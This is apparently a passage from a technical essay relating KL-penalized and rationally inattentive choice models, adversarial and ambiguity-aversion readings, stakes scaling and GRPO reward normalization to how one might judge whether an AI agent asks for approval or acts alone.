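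The earlier definition of caution, as closeness to the default, is of little use for this agent because its default is simply its average behaviour, whatever that is. A judge needs an outside standard, such as how often the agent acts alone when there is a trap.

### Older routes to the logit rule

Economists used the logit rule long before rational inattention. In the random-utility model, the agent adds a separate random error to each action's payoff and picks the action with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are logit. This distribution is a lopsided, bell-like curve that describes the largest of many random draws. Matějka and McKay credit Daniel McFadden and John Yellott with proving that only extreme-value errors give the logit rule in this model. They add that nobody has a clear economic or psychological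 reason why the errors should take that form.

Duncan Luce started instead from an axiom about choice probabilities. If an agent picks x twice as often as y from one menu, it must do so from every menu that contains both. We can then assign each option x a number v(x) such that the agent chooses x with probability proportional to exp(v(x)).

The three accounts differ on where the randomness comes from. In random utility, it comes from errors in evaluation or from variation in taste that an observer cannot see. Luce takes the probabilities as given and proposes no mechanism. In rational inattention, it comes from what the agent still doesn't know after learning. The agent picks the action that looks best after each message, but it has chosen to receive messages that are sometimes wrong.

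Under rational inattention, adding an option to a menu can make an existing option *more* likely to be chosen, which no random-utility model allows. Matějka and McKay prove this with a case in which the new option offers a large gain in one state and a large loss in the other. This gives the agent good reason to learn the state, and once it knows, it sometimes takes an option that it previously ignored. In the table's row with 10% traps, adding such an option would make checking worthwhile, and the agent would resume asking.

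### Between a fixed and a chosen default

Engh's *Inattention to States and Characteristics* combines the two kinds of default in one formula. The paper starts from a gap in Matějka and McKay's model. A buyer of health insurance may be unsure of both his health risk and which of two contracts offers more cover. By itself, a recommendation to take contract 1 gives no information about his health risk, and its standard information cost is the same whether or not he already knew that risk.

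In Engh's model, the agent chooses among *characteristics*, such as high or low cover, without seeing which option has which. The environment has an ambient distribution φ, which describes how often the agent would come across each characteristic if it took no trouble to select. φ may reflect what is in stock, what is on the best shelf or what appears at the top of a screen. The agent pays λ per nat for matching its choice to the state and ηλ per nat for making its average choice differ from φ, where η lies between 0 and 1. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to

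φ(x)^η · p(x)^(1−η) · exp(u(x, θ)/λ),

where p(x) is the agent's average probability of choosing x and u(x, θ) is the utility of x in state θ. At η = 0 this is Matějka and McKay's rule. At η = 1, p drops out and φ becomes a fixed default, as in KL-regularized choice.

If η is positive, the agent gives every characteristic in φ some probability, even one that is worse in every state, because the marginal gain from raising a probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Bad contracts therefore continue to sell if there are enough of them.

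In the trap example, with φ set to 99% asking and η = 0.5, the formula makes the agent act alone in 82% of safe cases and 1.1% of trapped ones. When only 10% of tasks have traps, it acts alone in 93% of safe cases and 3% of trapped ones. An agent with η = 0 would then act alone every time, so even a half-weight penalty on average behaviour is enough here to keep the agent checking.

Engh insists that φ must be settled before the agent decides what to learn and should not absorb differences in utility. The same two requirements apply to any claim that an AI agent has a fixed default.

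### Deciding which kind of default an agent has

One needs to check the training setup to find out where the reference distribution comes from and whether anything the agent does can change it.

If the reference is a frozen model, a uniform distribution or a written rule, the default is fixed. A judge can then put an upper bound on the risk in a single situation without knowing how common that situation is. For example, if a risky action has default odds of 1 to 99 and scores 4 units higher than the alternative, the softmax rule gives it odds of about 0.55 to 1 when the KL penalty has a weight of 1. The bound is only as accurate as the score and the default, and it assumes that training reached the optimum.

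The agent chooses its own default if the penalty is on the mutual information between what it observes and what it does. The same is true if developers train the reference to imitate the agent's average behaviour across all tasks. Caplin and colleagues describe a standard method that works this way, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which solves for the softmax policy, replaces the default with that policy's average over states, and repeats. In the trap example, starting from a default that acts alone 1% of the time, the successive averages are 17.8%, 47.5%, 54.5% and 56.2%, and they converge to 56.9%, a limit that doesn't depend on the cautious starting point.

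To judge such an agent's caution, one needs the payoffs and the agent's beliefs about how often each state occurs. One can then apply the test for ignored actions to the cautious option and find the price of information or the trap rate at which the agent stops choosing it. The answer is more reliable for routine work than for emergencies. Maćkowiak and colleagues conjecture that rational inattention best describes repeated decisions with plenty of available information, and that it fits new, one-off decisions less well because the agent has had no chance to learn what deserves attention.

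Some training runs periodically replace the reference with the latest policy. This resembles the Blahut–Arimoto method, but the result differs because the new reference keeps what the policy has learned about each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. If each round reaches its optimum, every reset multiplies the odds by another factor of exp(βU). This means n rounds at β have the same effect as one round at nβ, so the number of resets matters as much as the penalty coefficient. The agent from the first example, which gains 1 unit by acting alone, does so 2.7% of the time after one round at β = 1 and 99.6% of the time after ten, although the coefficient in the configuration file hasn't changed.

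## Reading the same penalty as protection against an adversary

On the information-cost reading, an agent stays near its default because thinking or learning uses resources. Ortega and Lee offer another reading of the same penalty, showing that maximizing expected utility minus a KL term is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary, who sees the agent's policy and then lowers the payoffs of the actions it favours. If that is what the penalty does, a KL-penalized agent is hedging against errors in its own reward. That would be a reason to trust it, though how good a reason depends on which errors the adversary can produce.

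### The game behind the penalty

Suppose the adversary subtracts an amount C(a) from the payoff of each action a. A negative C(a) raises the payoff. For a single action, consider the expression

π(a)·C − (1/β)·π0(a)·exp(βC).

As C increases, the exponential term eventually overtakes the linear one, so the expression has a single peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives π(a) = π0(a)·exp(βC), or

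C*(a) = (1/β)·log[π(a)/π0(a)].

Putting C* back into the expression and summing over all actions gives (1/β)·KL(π‖π0) − 1/β. The KL penalty is therefore itself the result of a maximization:

(1/β)·KL(π‖π0) = max_C { Σ π(a)·C(a) − (1/β)·[Σ π0(a)·exp(βC(a)) − 1] }.

This is an example of convex duality, a technique for rewriting a curved function as the highest of a family of straight lines. Because KL enters the agent's objective with a minus sign, the maximum turns into a minimum:

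J(π) = min_C { Σ π(a)·[U(a) − C(a)] + (1/β)·[Σ π0(a)·exp(βC(a)) − 1] }.

The first sum is the agent's expected utility after the adversary's subtractions. The second is the adversary's penalty, which counts in the agent's favour. The penalty grows exponentially with the amount subtracted and is weighted by the default, so the adversary can subtract a lot from an action that is rare under the default but very little from a common one.

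Ortega and Lee leave out the factor 1/β in front of the penalty. This shifts every C*(a) by the same constant, −(1/β)·log β, and does not change the policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) use the version above in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*.

### The adversary in the running example

In the example with β = 1, where acting alone is worth 1 unit and asking 0, the softmax policy acts alone 2.7% of the time instead of 1%. Against that policy, the adversary subtracts log(0.0267/0.01) ≈ 0.983 from acting alone. For asking, the formula gives log(0.9733/0.99) ≈ −0.017, so the adversary adds 0.017. Both actions are then worth 0.017, which is also the value of the objective.

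Ortega and Lee prove that this always happens. For the softmax policy, C*(a) = U(a) − (1/β)·log Z, so every action has the same net payoff of (1/β)·log Z. Other policies leave the net payoffs unequal:

| Probability of acting alone | Net payoff of acting alone | Net payoff of asking | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2.7% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 50% | −2.91 | 0.68 | −1.11 |

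If the agent keeps to its default, the adversary changes nothing, and the agent would gain by acting alone more often. If it acts alone half the time, the adversary lowers the payoff of acting alone so much that asking becomes better. The two options are equally good when the agent acts alone 2.7% of the time.

The softmax policy and the adversary's subtractions form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. The subtractions make the agent's payoffs equal, so any other policy would do just as well against them. But they are the adversary's best reply only to the softmax policy.

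With a weaker penalty, the adversary still cancels the agent's preference. At β = 10, the adversary subtracts 0.46 from acting alone and adds 0.54 to asking, which again closes the gap of 1 unit. The agent now acts alone 99.6% of the time, because at this β it must depart much further from the default before the adversary makes changes of that size.

### Which reward errors the guarantee covers

Brekelmans and colleagues replace the adversary's penalty with a limit. The adversary may make any changes that satisfy

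Σ π0(a)·exp(βC(a)) ≤ 1.

The rewards U − C that the adversary can reach in this way form the *robust set*. Under every reward in this set, a policy π earns an expected reward of at least J(π), the value of the penalized objective under the original reward. By the duality formula, (1/β)·KL is at least Σ π(a)·C(a) minus the penalty term. Inside the robust set the penalty term is zero or negative, so the adversary cannot reduce the agent's expected reward by more than the KL penalty does.

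The guarantee holds for any policy, whether or not it has been trained to the optimum. The softmax policy has the highest guaranteed level, which is 0.017 in the example.

However, the set is narrower than readers might expect from the word "robust". No term in the sum can exceed 1, so the adversary can subtract at most (1/β)·log(1/π0(a)) from any one action. For acting alone, this limit is 4.6 units at β = 1 and 0.18 at β = 25. At β = 25, the agent almost always acts alone, even though it is protected against only a small overestimate.

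The adversary must also raise the reward for some actions if it lowers the reward for others. If it subtracts anything from the reward for acting alone and leaves the reward for asking unchanged, the sum rises above 1. More generally, the condition implies that the average change in reward under the default policy is never a loss, so the default policy does at least as well as expected under every reward in the set.

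Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that their result is particularly relevant when an agent learns its reward from human preferences and is uncertain about it. But the guarantee doesn't cover a reward model that overrates one exploit and is right about everything else. However small the error, the true reward lies outside the robust set, because the model doesn't underrate any other action to offset it. If acting alone is really worth 0 instead of 1, the agent earns 0, which is below the guaranteed 0.017.

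One can extend the guarantee to errors of any kind by lowering its level. Subtracting the constant (1/β)·log E_π0[exp(βC)] from every C(a) brings the changes back within the limit, so for any error C

E_π[U − C] ≥ J(π) − (1/β)·log E_π0[exp(βC)].

If acting alone is actually worth 0, the right-hand side is 0.017 − 0.017 = 0, which is exactly what the agent earns. If acting alone is actually a disaster worth −100, the bound falls to −96.4, which is too low to be useful. The agent loses 2.7 units on average, while the default policy would have lost 1. The agent is protected here by a default that rarely acts alone, and optimizing the reward has weakened that protection.

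Even within the robust set, the guarantee concerns an average and sets no lower bound on any single outcome. It also assumes that the agent is right about how its actions change the world, since the adversary alters only rewards.

### The adversary in a grid world

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small grid in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for stepping into water and gets nothing otherwise. They trained agents with a uniform default and several penalty strengths, then calculated the adversary's best response to each policy. In a multi-step task, an action's payoff includes the discounted value of what follows. At the optimum, the adversary subtracts the action's *advantage*, the amount by which the action's payoff exceeds the value of the state.

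In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right towards the goal and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A strong penalty protects the agent against large changes but guarantees only a low level of reward, while a weak penalty makes the policy almost deterministic and protects only against small changes.

These changes come from applying a formula to the trained policies. The grid world therefore shows how the adversary would change the reward, but doesn't test how well agents cope when someone actually changes it.

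They also used the equal-payoff property to confirm that their agents had reached the optimum. In principle, a judge can check a language model the same way, by computing the reward minus (1/β)·log(π/π0) for several responses to one prompt. If the results differ, training fell short of the optimum, and predictions that rely on the softmax formula may be inaccurate.

### One policy, several possible adversaries

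The adversary is a way of describing the objective, and one policy can have several such descriptions. With a uniform default, for example, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, both give the better action a probability of 73%. Under the KL penalty, the adversary lowers the better action's value by 0.38 and raises the worse one's by 0.62. Under the entropy bonus, it raises both values, the better action's by 0.31 and the worse one's by 1.31.

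Brekelmans and colleagues show that this difference led to a strange conclusion in Eysenbach and Levine's earlier entropy-based analysis, which suggested that a stronger penalty might make a policy less robust. The KL version gives the opposite result, although the policies are the same. Derman and colleagues associate the KL penalty with a smaller robust set of a different shape.

The same U, π0 and β therefore give the same policy, whether the KL term is read as a cost of thinking or as a defence against bad rewards. The readings differ on when 1/β should change. It should fall when computing takes fewer resources on the information-cost reading, and when the reward becomes more trustworthy on the adversary reading.

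*Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) gives the same two interpretations for an economic model. In the model, an agent maximizes its expected utility minus a convex cost that depends on its choice probabilities. If the cost is proportional to p·log p for each option, the result is the ordinary logit rule. The agent can be read as finding it costly to carry out its intended choice carefully, as in control-cost models. It can also be read as unsure of its own true utility, so it randomizes to guard against a malevolent Nature that picks the utilities after seeing its choice probabilities.

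Fudenberg and colleagues connect the malevolent-Nature interpretation to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer options that do well across several candidate probability distributions when no single one can be trusted. The ambiguity here concerns only how much the agent values each option. A KL penalty on the policy does not represent doubts about the state of the world, such as whether a task contains a hidden trap, though a judge who hears that an AI agent is "ambiguity averse" is more likely to think of doubts of that kind.

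### Ambiguity about the state of the world

The classic evidence for ambiguity aversion is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. Expected utility theory cannot explain this preference, because someone who is indifferent between red and black in the unknown urn must assign each a probability of one half, which makes the two urns equally good.

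One model that can explain it comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who proposed *multiplier preferences* for decision makers with a best guess about the world that they do not fully trust. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes their criterion as a game against Nature. The agent has a baseline belief p about the state. Nature may replace it with another belief q, but is charged θ per nat of divergence from p. The value of an option with utility u(s) in state s is

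min_q { E_q[u] + θ·KL(q‖p) } = −θ·log E_p[exp(−u/θ)].

The softmax calculation that gave (1/β)·log Z for the agent's own policy also shows that the maximum of E_q[−u] − θ·KL(q‖p) over q is θ·log E_p[exp(−u/θ)]. Reversing the sign gives the equality. The worst-case belief q is proportional to p(s)·exp(−u(s)/θ), so it gives extra weight to states in which the option does badly.

A large θ means the agent trusts its baseline, and at θ = ∞ it maximizes expected utility. With θ = 1 and a prize worth 1 unit, the agent values a bet on the unknown urn at 0.38 and a bet on the known urn at 0.5. Whichever colour it bets on from the unknown urn, it acts as if that colour had a 27% chance of coming up.

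The softmax value uses almost the same formula with the opposite sign in the exponent:

- Softmax value: (1/β)·log E_π0[exp(βU)], which is never below the average under π0.
- Multiplier value: −θ·log E_p[exp(−u/θ)], which is never above the average under p.

For an even split between payoffs of 1 and 0, with β = θ = 1, the softmax value is 0.62 and the multiplier value is 0.38. The softmax value is higher because the agent selects its own actions and tilts the default towards good ones, while in the multiplier case nature selects the belief about the state and tilts it towards bad ones.

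KL also plays a different role in the two games. In multiplier preferences, the adversary incurs the KL penalty for distorting a belief. In Ortega and Lee's game, the agent's own KL penalty stands in for an adversary who changes rewards and incurs an exponential penalty.

Multiplier preferences belong to a broader class that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini call *variational preferences*, in which Nature's penalty can take many forms besides KL. Strzalecki proves that multiplier preferences are the members of this class that also satisfy a version of the *sure-thing principle*, by which a choice between two options should not depend on states in which they give the same result. Equivalently, when the odds are unknown, an agent with multiplier preferences ranks options by the expected value of −exp(−u/θ), as a more risk-averse agent would. Telling ambiguity aversion from extra risk aversion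 therefore requires choices between known and unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's experiment.

An agent with these preferences may still be exposed to hazards it has failed to imagine. KL(q‖p) is infinite if q gives positive probability to a state that the baseline p rules out, so Nature never chooses such a q. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* develops a theory for agents who worry that the correct model may lie outside the set they consider.

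### Both penalties in one agent

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, built a planner with one KL term for acting and another for its model of the world. In the notation used here, the planner first gives each action a value V_θ(a), calculated under the worst belief about the environment's unknown features. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to π0(a)·exp(β·V_θ(a)). The paper uses α for this β, and a negative β for −1/θ.

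The trap example shows how the two terms differ. In one task, acting alone is certain to yield 1 unit. In the other, it yields 4 or −2 with even odds, as before, but the agent does not trust those odds. The average is 1 in both tasks. With the same default of asking 99% of the time, the probability of acting alone is:

| Agent | Certain payoff of 1 | Payoff of 4 or −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty | 100% | 100% |
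| Policy penalty only (β = 1) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Ambiguity aversion only (θ = 1) | 100% | 0% |
| Both (β = 1, θ = 1) | 2.7% | 0.27% |

The agent with only a policy penalty treats the two tasks alike. One can still describe it as playing against an adversary, but that adversary subtracts 0.98 from the value of acting alone in both tasks, because it responds only to how far the policy is from the default. The ambiguity-averse agent has no default policy. It acts alone when the payoff is certain, but when there may be a trap, it behaves as if a trap were 99.8% likely, values acting alone at −1.31, and asks instead.

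Ambiguity aversion about states is thus a different objective from a KL penalty on the policy, and the two can lead to different behaviour in the same task. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask. At θ = 5, the agent trusts its estimate more and values acting alone at 0.15, so without a policy penalty it always acts alone.

Grau-Moya and colleagues found a similar separation in simulations. Their agent had to cross a grid to a goal worth 1 unit while avoiding holes that cost 1 unit. Some squares were "chance tiles", which pushed the agent in directions it could not predict. With a uniform default, a strong policy penalty makes the agent's movements erratic. The researchers varied both terms and recorded which route the agent planned:

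| | Pessimistic about chance tiles | Optimistic about chance tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Strong policy penalty (β = 3) | Upper broad corridor | Lower broad corridor |
| Weaker policy penalty (β = 11) | Upper narrow corridor | Lower narrow corridor |

The policy penalty determined how wide a corridor the agent chose. An agent that expects to make random missteps avoids narrow passages beside holes, while a more precise one can take the shorter route. The agent's attitude to unknown transitions determined whether it crossed the chance tiles in the lower part of the grid or avoided them by going through the upper part.

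The two terms also respond differently to evidence. As the agent learns how the chance tiles work, it has less uncertainty to be pessimistic or optimistic about, so the term for the world model stops affecting its behaviour. The policy penalty remains. In the trap example, an agent with both penalties and an agent with only the policy penalty each act alone 35.5% of the time once they know for certain that a task is safe.

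In a second experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues let the agent update its beliefs over 300 steps. A stronger policy penalty led to more exploration but could reduce the reward in the long run. Optimism about the chance tiles also increased exploration, without that lasting loss of reward, although very optimistic agents could persist with bad policies for a while. The experiment tested only optimistic settings. A pessimistic agent may take much longer to lose its caution, because it learns about chance tiles only by entering them and plans routes that avoid them.

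## Check what happens when the stakes rise

An agent may ask for approval when a mistake would waste a few minutes, yet act alone when a great deal depends on the result. To test for this, an evaluator can multiply every utility, losses as well as gains, by a stakes factor c, keep the default and the penalty coefficient fixed, let the agent optimize again, and record how often it takes the risky action. Raising only the reward for acting alone would be a different test, because it would change which action looks better and the relative sizes of the differences between actions.

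### A fixed price per nat

In the softmax rule, β and U appear only as the product βU. Multiplying utilities by c therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by c. For the agent that asks 99% of the time by default and sees a gain of 1 unit in acting alone, the odds of acting alone at β = 1 are exp(c)/99:

| Stakes factor c | Probability of acting alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 60% |
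| 10 | 99.6% |

Abandoning the default altogether still subtracts 4.6 units from the objective. But at c = 10 the agent can gain 10 units, so the penalty no longer restrains it.

A judge can calculate in advance how far the stakes must rise before the restraint fails. The odds are even when c = log 99 / (β × the original utility gap), which is 4.6 here. With a KL coefficient (1/β) of 0.04, a common value in language-model training, c would be 0.18, so this agent would already be past even odds at its original stakes.

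The result is the same for an agent that faces an information cost when it learns about its situation. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all payoffs by c at a fixed information cost is equivalent to keeping the payoffs and dividing the information cost by c. Because more is at stake, the agent processes more information and becomes more likely to pick the action with the highest payoff.

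Higher stakes can make such an agent more careful. In the earlier trap example, the rationally inattentive agent with an information cost of 5 per nat fell into every trap. Multiplying its payoffs by 5 has the same effect as lowering that cost to 1 per nat, so the agent would start checking and act alone in only 15.2% of trapped tasks. If the agent with a fixed default can tell trapped tasks from safe ones, it also acts alone less often in trapped tasks and more often in safe ones as the stakes rise.

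Higher stakes push a KL-penalized agent towards whatever its utilities rank highest in the situation as it understands it. This improves its choices if the utilities are right and the agent can recognize danger. But if acting alone only looks better because of an error in the reward, raising the stakes removes the default policy's protection against that error.

### Ambiguity aversion reacts the other way

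Now take an agent with multiplier preferences, which values each option under a pessimistic belief and charges its imaginary adversary θ per nat for distorting the baseline. It can refuse, for a payoff of 0, or accept a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The gamble's expected payoff is 1.7. At θ = 10, its value to this agent is

−10·log(0.9·exp(−0.3) + 0.1·exp(1)) ≈ 0.63,

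so the agent accepts. With both payoffs doubled, the value is

−10·log(0.9·exp(−0.6) + 0.1·exp(2)) ≈ −2.09,

and the agent refuses, although the expected payoff has risen to 3.4. The switch comes when the payoffs are about 1.41 times their original size.

Much as in the softmax case, multiplying payoffs by c has the same effect on the ranking of options as dividing θ by c. But θ restrains the adversary, whereas 1/β restrains the agent. Doubling the payoffs doubles the damage from a given distortion but leaves its penalty unchanged, so the adversary distorts the belief further. The worst-case probability of the loss rises from 29% when the loss is 10 to 60% when it is 20.

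One agent can show both effects. Suppose a planner with both penalties, at β = 1 and θ = 5, asks 99% of the time by default and faces the two tasks from the previous section. Acting alone gains 1 for certain in the first task and yields either 4 or −2 in the second, at even odds that the planner doesn't trust.

| Stakes factor c | Acts alone, certain gain | Acts alone, untrusted odds |
|---|---|---|
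| 1 | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 60% | about 0.001% |

If we tested this agent only on the uncertain task, we would conclude that it becomes safer as the stakes rise. The stakes test therefore needs at least one task where the risky action's outcome is uncertain and one where it is certain.

### A cap on nats removes the effect

In the budget form, multiplying all utilities by c multiplies every policy's expected utility by c, so the ranking of policies under the cap stays the same. With a cap of 0.0097 nats, the agent in the first example acts alone 2.7% of the time whether the gain is 1 unit or 1,000. But the extra utility it could get from one more nat rises in proportion to c.

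Matějka and McKay point to the same difference between their model and Sims's original one. An agent can decide to process more information when the stakes are high only if it faces an information cost rather than a fixed limit.

A cap on the adversary works similarly. Suppose the adversary may move the belief by at most 0.044 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of the loss from 10% to 20%. The gamble is then worth 0.4 at the original payoffs and 0.8 when they double, so the agent accepts both times. It would refuse both gambles if the cap were above about 0.072 nats.

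Economists call these *constraint preferences*, as opposed to multiplier preferences. *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice* (Pathak, 2002) reviews how the two are related. For a given decision problem, some θ leads to the same solution as a given cap, but no single θ reproduces the capped agent's whole ranking of options. In the gamble, θ = 16 gives the same worst-case belief as the cap of 0.044 nats. After the payoffs double, matching the cap requires θ = 32.

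| | Price form | Budget form |
|---|---|---|
| Information cost (KL penalty on the policy) | Acts alone 2.7% of the time at c = 1 and 60% at c = 5 | Acts alone 2.7% of the time at every c |
| Ambiguity about states (adversary distorts beliefs) | Accepts the gamble at c = 1 and refuses it at c = 2 | Makes the same choice at every c |

The stakes test can separate a policy penalty from ambiguity aversion only if both put a fixed weight on KL divergence. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change with the stakes, the judge learns something about the constraint but little about its purpose.

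### Should the penalty grow with the stakes?

The information-cost and adversary readings of a policy penalty lead to different conclusions about whether a designer should hold the coefficient fixed when the stakes rise.

If 1/β is the cost of processing a nat, it should not depend on what the decision is about. Working out which of two transfers to approve takes the same computation whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. An agent that leaves its default more readily when the amounts are in millions is then responding sensibly, because the same computation brings a larger gain.

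If 1/β is meant to protect against errors in the reward, the right β at higher stakes depends on how those errors scale. At β = 1, the adversary from the previous section can subtract at most 4.6 units from the reward for acting alone, which is 4.6 times the apparent gain. If the stakes rise tenfold, the limit is still 4.6 units, now less than half of the apparent gain. The condition that defines the robust set in Brekelmans and colleagues contains the errors only in the product βC. If every error C becomes ten times as large, the agent therefore keeps the same protection only if β falls to a tenth of its value. The odds of acting alone then stay the same, so the designer has in effect cancelled the increase in stakes.

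However, errors need not grow in proportion to rewards. Suppose a score is the sum of ten items instead of one, and each item has an independent error of the same typical size. The utility gap grows tenfold, but the typical error grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If 1/β is raised by that factor, the agent acts alone 19% of the time, compared with 2.7% if 1/β is raised tenfold and 99.6% if it is left unchanged. If the measurement error stays the same size as the stakes rise, the adversary reading gives no reason to raise 1/β at all.

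A developer who defends the penalty as protection against reward errors should therefore have evidence of how large those errors are on high-stakes tasks. Without that evidence, it is hard to defend either keeping the coefficient fixed or raising it in proportion to the stakes.

### Rescaled robustness in portfolio choice

Finance has a worked example of a penalty that grows with the stakes. In *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, Maenhout (2004) studies an investor who worries that the model of market returns may be wrong. He finds that guarding against this possibility sharply reduces the investor's demand for shares.

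Scaling is a problem because economists usually want the share of wealth an investor puts into stocks to be independent of how wealthy the investor is. Preferences with this property are called *homothetic*, and multiplier preferences lack it. With the standard power utility, C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), multiplying consumption C by a constant multiplies utility by another constant, which acts as a stakes factor. At a risk aversion of γ = 3, doubling consumption in every outcome divides all utilities by four, so with a fixed θ the investor would worry less about the model being wrong as wealth grew.

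Maenhout's solution is to make θ proportional to the investor's value function V, the expected utility from the current position onwards. In a 2001 version that Pathak examines, θ = (1−γ)·V/k, where k measures the desire for robustness. Any factor that multiplies utility now multiplies θ too and cancels out. For one risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ, and a riskless rate r, the share of wealth in the risky asset becomes

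(μ − r) / [(γ + k)·σ²].

Without robustness, k is 0 and this is Robert Merton's rule. With an excess return of 6%, a volatility of 20% and γ = 2, the investor then puts 75% of wealth into the asset. At k = 3, the share is 30% at any level of wealth.

Pathak objects that scale invariance should come from the preferences themselves, whereas Maenhout alters a parameter midway through the solution. The case for multiplier preferences rested partly on their link to max-min expected utility, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's theory of an agent who ranks options by their worst expected utility over a set of beliefs. The theorem that establishes this link treats θ as the multiplier on a cap and requires θ to be constant. Pathak argues that once θ depends on V, it is no longer clear that the model describes aversion to uncertainty. He also considers it misleading that later papers that adopted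 the rescaling called it a normalization, because it changes the decision problem.

Maenhout also shows that the rescaled investor behaves like one who expects a lower return. In the example, the worst-case excess return is always 2.4% instead of 6%. He interprets the effect as extra risk aversion, but the two descriptions are indistinguishable with a single risky asset.

Pathak's alternative is to cap the nats at each moment, which is the budget form again. The cap subtracts a fixed amount from the expected return and gives a portfolio share that doesn't depend on wealth, while keeping the link to max-min expected utility. A cap of about 0.016 nats a year reproduces the 30% share, but the two models still respond differently when the market changes. If the excess return doubles to 12%, the rescaled investor raises the share to 60%, while the capped investor borrows to raise it to 105%.

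Pathak reports that the economist Costis Skiadas defended the rescaling as a natural generalization. Skiadas later started from homothetic preferences that allow for aversion to both risk and uncertainty, in *Scale-invariant asset pricing and consumption/portfolio choice with general attitudes toward risk* (2013). This avoids the complaint about altering the solution midway.

Pathak's objection partly applies to an AI agent whose developer raises 1/β in proportion to the rewards. The rule conveniently keeps the agent's behaviour stable, but this stability is not evidence that the agent's protection matches its actual reward errors. I think the proportional rule is a reasonable default when nobody knows how the errors scale, as long as nobody cites the agent's steady behaviour as evidence that its caution is well founded.

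### Reward normalization in language-model training

Some training methods rescale rewards automatically. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model produces several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and the standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Some later variants omit the division.

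Subtracting the average doesn't affect the stakes, because only differences in reward matter. Dividing by the standard deviation s removes the stakes from the normalized rewards. If all rewards are ten times as large, s is too, so the normalized rewards don't change. For a given s, maximizing E[U]/s minus k times the KL divergence is the same as maximizing E[U] minus k·s times the divergence. The effective penalty coefficient is therefore k·s, which rises in proportion to the stakes, much as θ does in Maenhout's model.

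The configured coefficient k can then overstate the agent's caution. In the running example, an agent that acts alone with probability p has s = √(p(1 − p)) at c = 1. When it acts alone 1% of the time, s is about 0.1, so a configured coefficient of 1 starts out as an effective coefficient of about 0.1. As the agent acts alone more often, s grows and the penalty becomes stronger. With very large groups and small training steps, training settles with the agent acting alone about 15% of the time, compared with 2.7% without the division. The 15% rate is the same at every c, so the agent passes the stakes test even though it is less cautious than its coefficient suggests.

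Real groups are small. With eight answers per group, about 92% of groups at the start would contain no instance of acting alone. All eight rewards in such a group would be equal, so the group would provide no reward signal.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation also removes differences in scale between tasks. Suppose half of the answers to each of two prompts are good and half are bad. A bad answer to the first prompt contains a typo and loses 1 unit, while a bad answer to the second deletes a database and loses 100. After normalization, good answers score 1 and bad answers −1 for both prompts, so training discourages the typo as strongly as the deletion. Dividing by the standard deviation across a whole batch of prompts would still cancel a common factor c but would preserve the ratio of 100 between the two tasks.

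A judge needs to know whether and where the algorithm rescales rewards before interpreting the test. If the algorithm divides rewards by their spread within each group, multiplying the raw rewards by c and retraining will show no change, whatever the penalty is for. Multiplying by c after normalization does test the penalty. Telling a trained model that the stakes are higher is a different experiment, because the model doesn't repeat its optimization when it reads the prompt. Its answer depends on how training rewarded responses to similar prompts.

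### Evidence from people

If people erred mainly to avoid the effort of attention, and that effort stayed fixed as rewards rose, large rewards should remove many of their errors. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi in 2019. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two on a different topic with a randomly assigned bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings for a correct answer. The larger bonus, about 130 US dollars, exceeded the median participant's monthly income.

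The questions covered four well-known sources of error: trusting a quick but wrong intuition, ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test result, choosing the wrong cards to check a rule, and letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Students with the large bonus spent 39% more time on average. Their accuracy changed much less:

| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Change with large bonus (percentage points) |
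|---|---|---|
| Resisting a quick intuition | 38% | +9.9 |
| Using base rates, abstract version | 11% | −2.7 |
| Using base rates, intuitive version | 25% | +7.5 |
| Checking a rule, abstract version | 19% | −4.8 |
| Checking a rule, intuitive version | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the first change is statistically significant. The influence of the irrelevant number did not shrink either. Enke and colleagues conclude that their results cast some doubt on rational inattention as an explanation of these errors.

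A rough calculation suggests that a fixed price fits badly even for the task that improved. If students choose between a right and a wrong answer by the softmax rule, with a fixed default and utility proportional to money, then going from 38% to 48% correct as the bonus rises a hundredfold implies a price of about 32,000 shillings per nat, or more than two and a half months' income. The true price would be lower if, as is likely, a hundred times the money is worth less than a hundred times as much to a student, but it would have to be far lower to be a plausible cost for a few minutes' thought.

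Enke and colleagues suggest that many participants didn't know the right way to look at the problem, and extra effort didn't help them find it. As in the budget form, accuracy hardly responds to stakes, but the limit here seems to be skill, since the students did spend more time.

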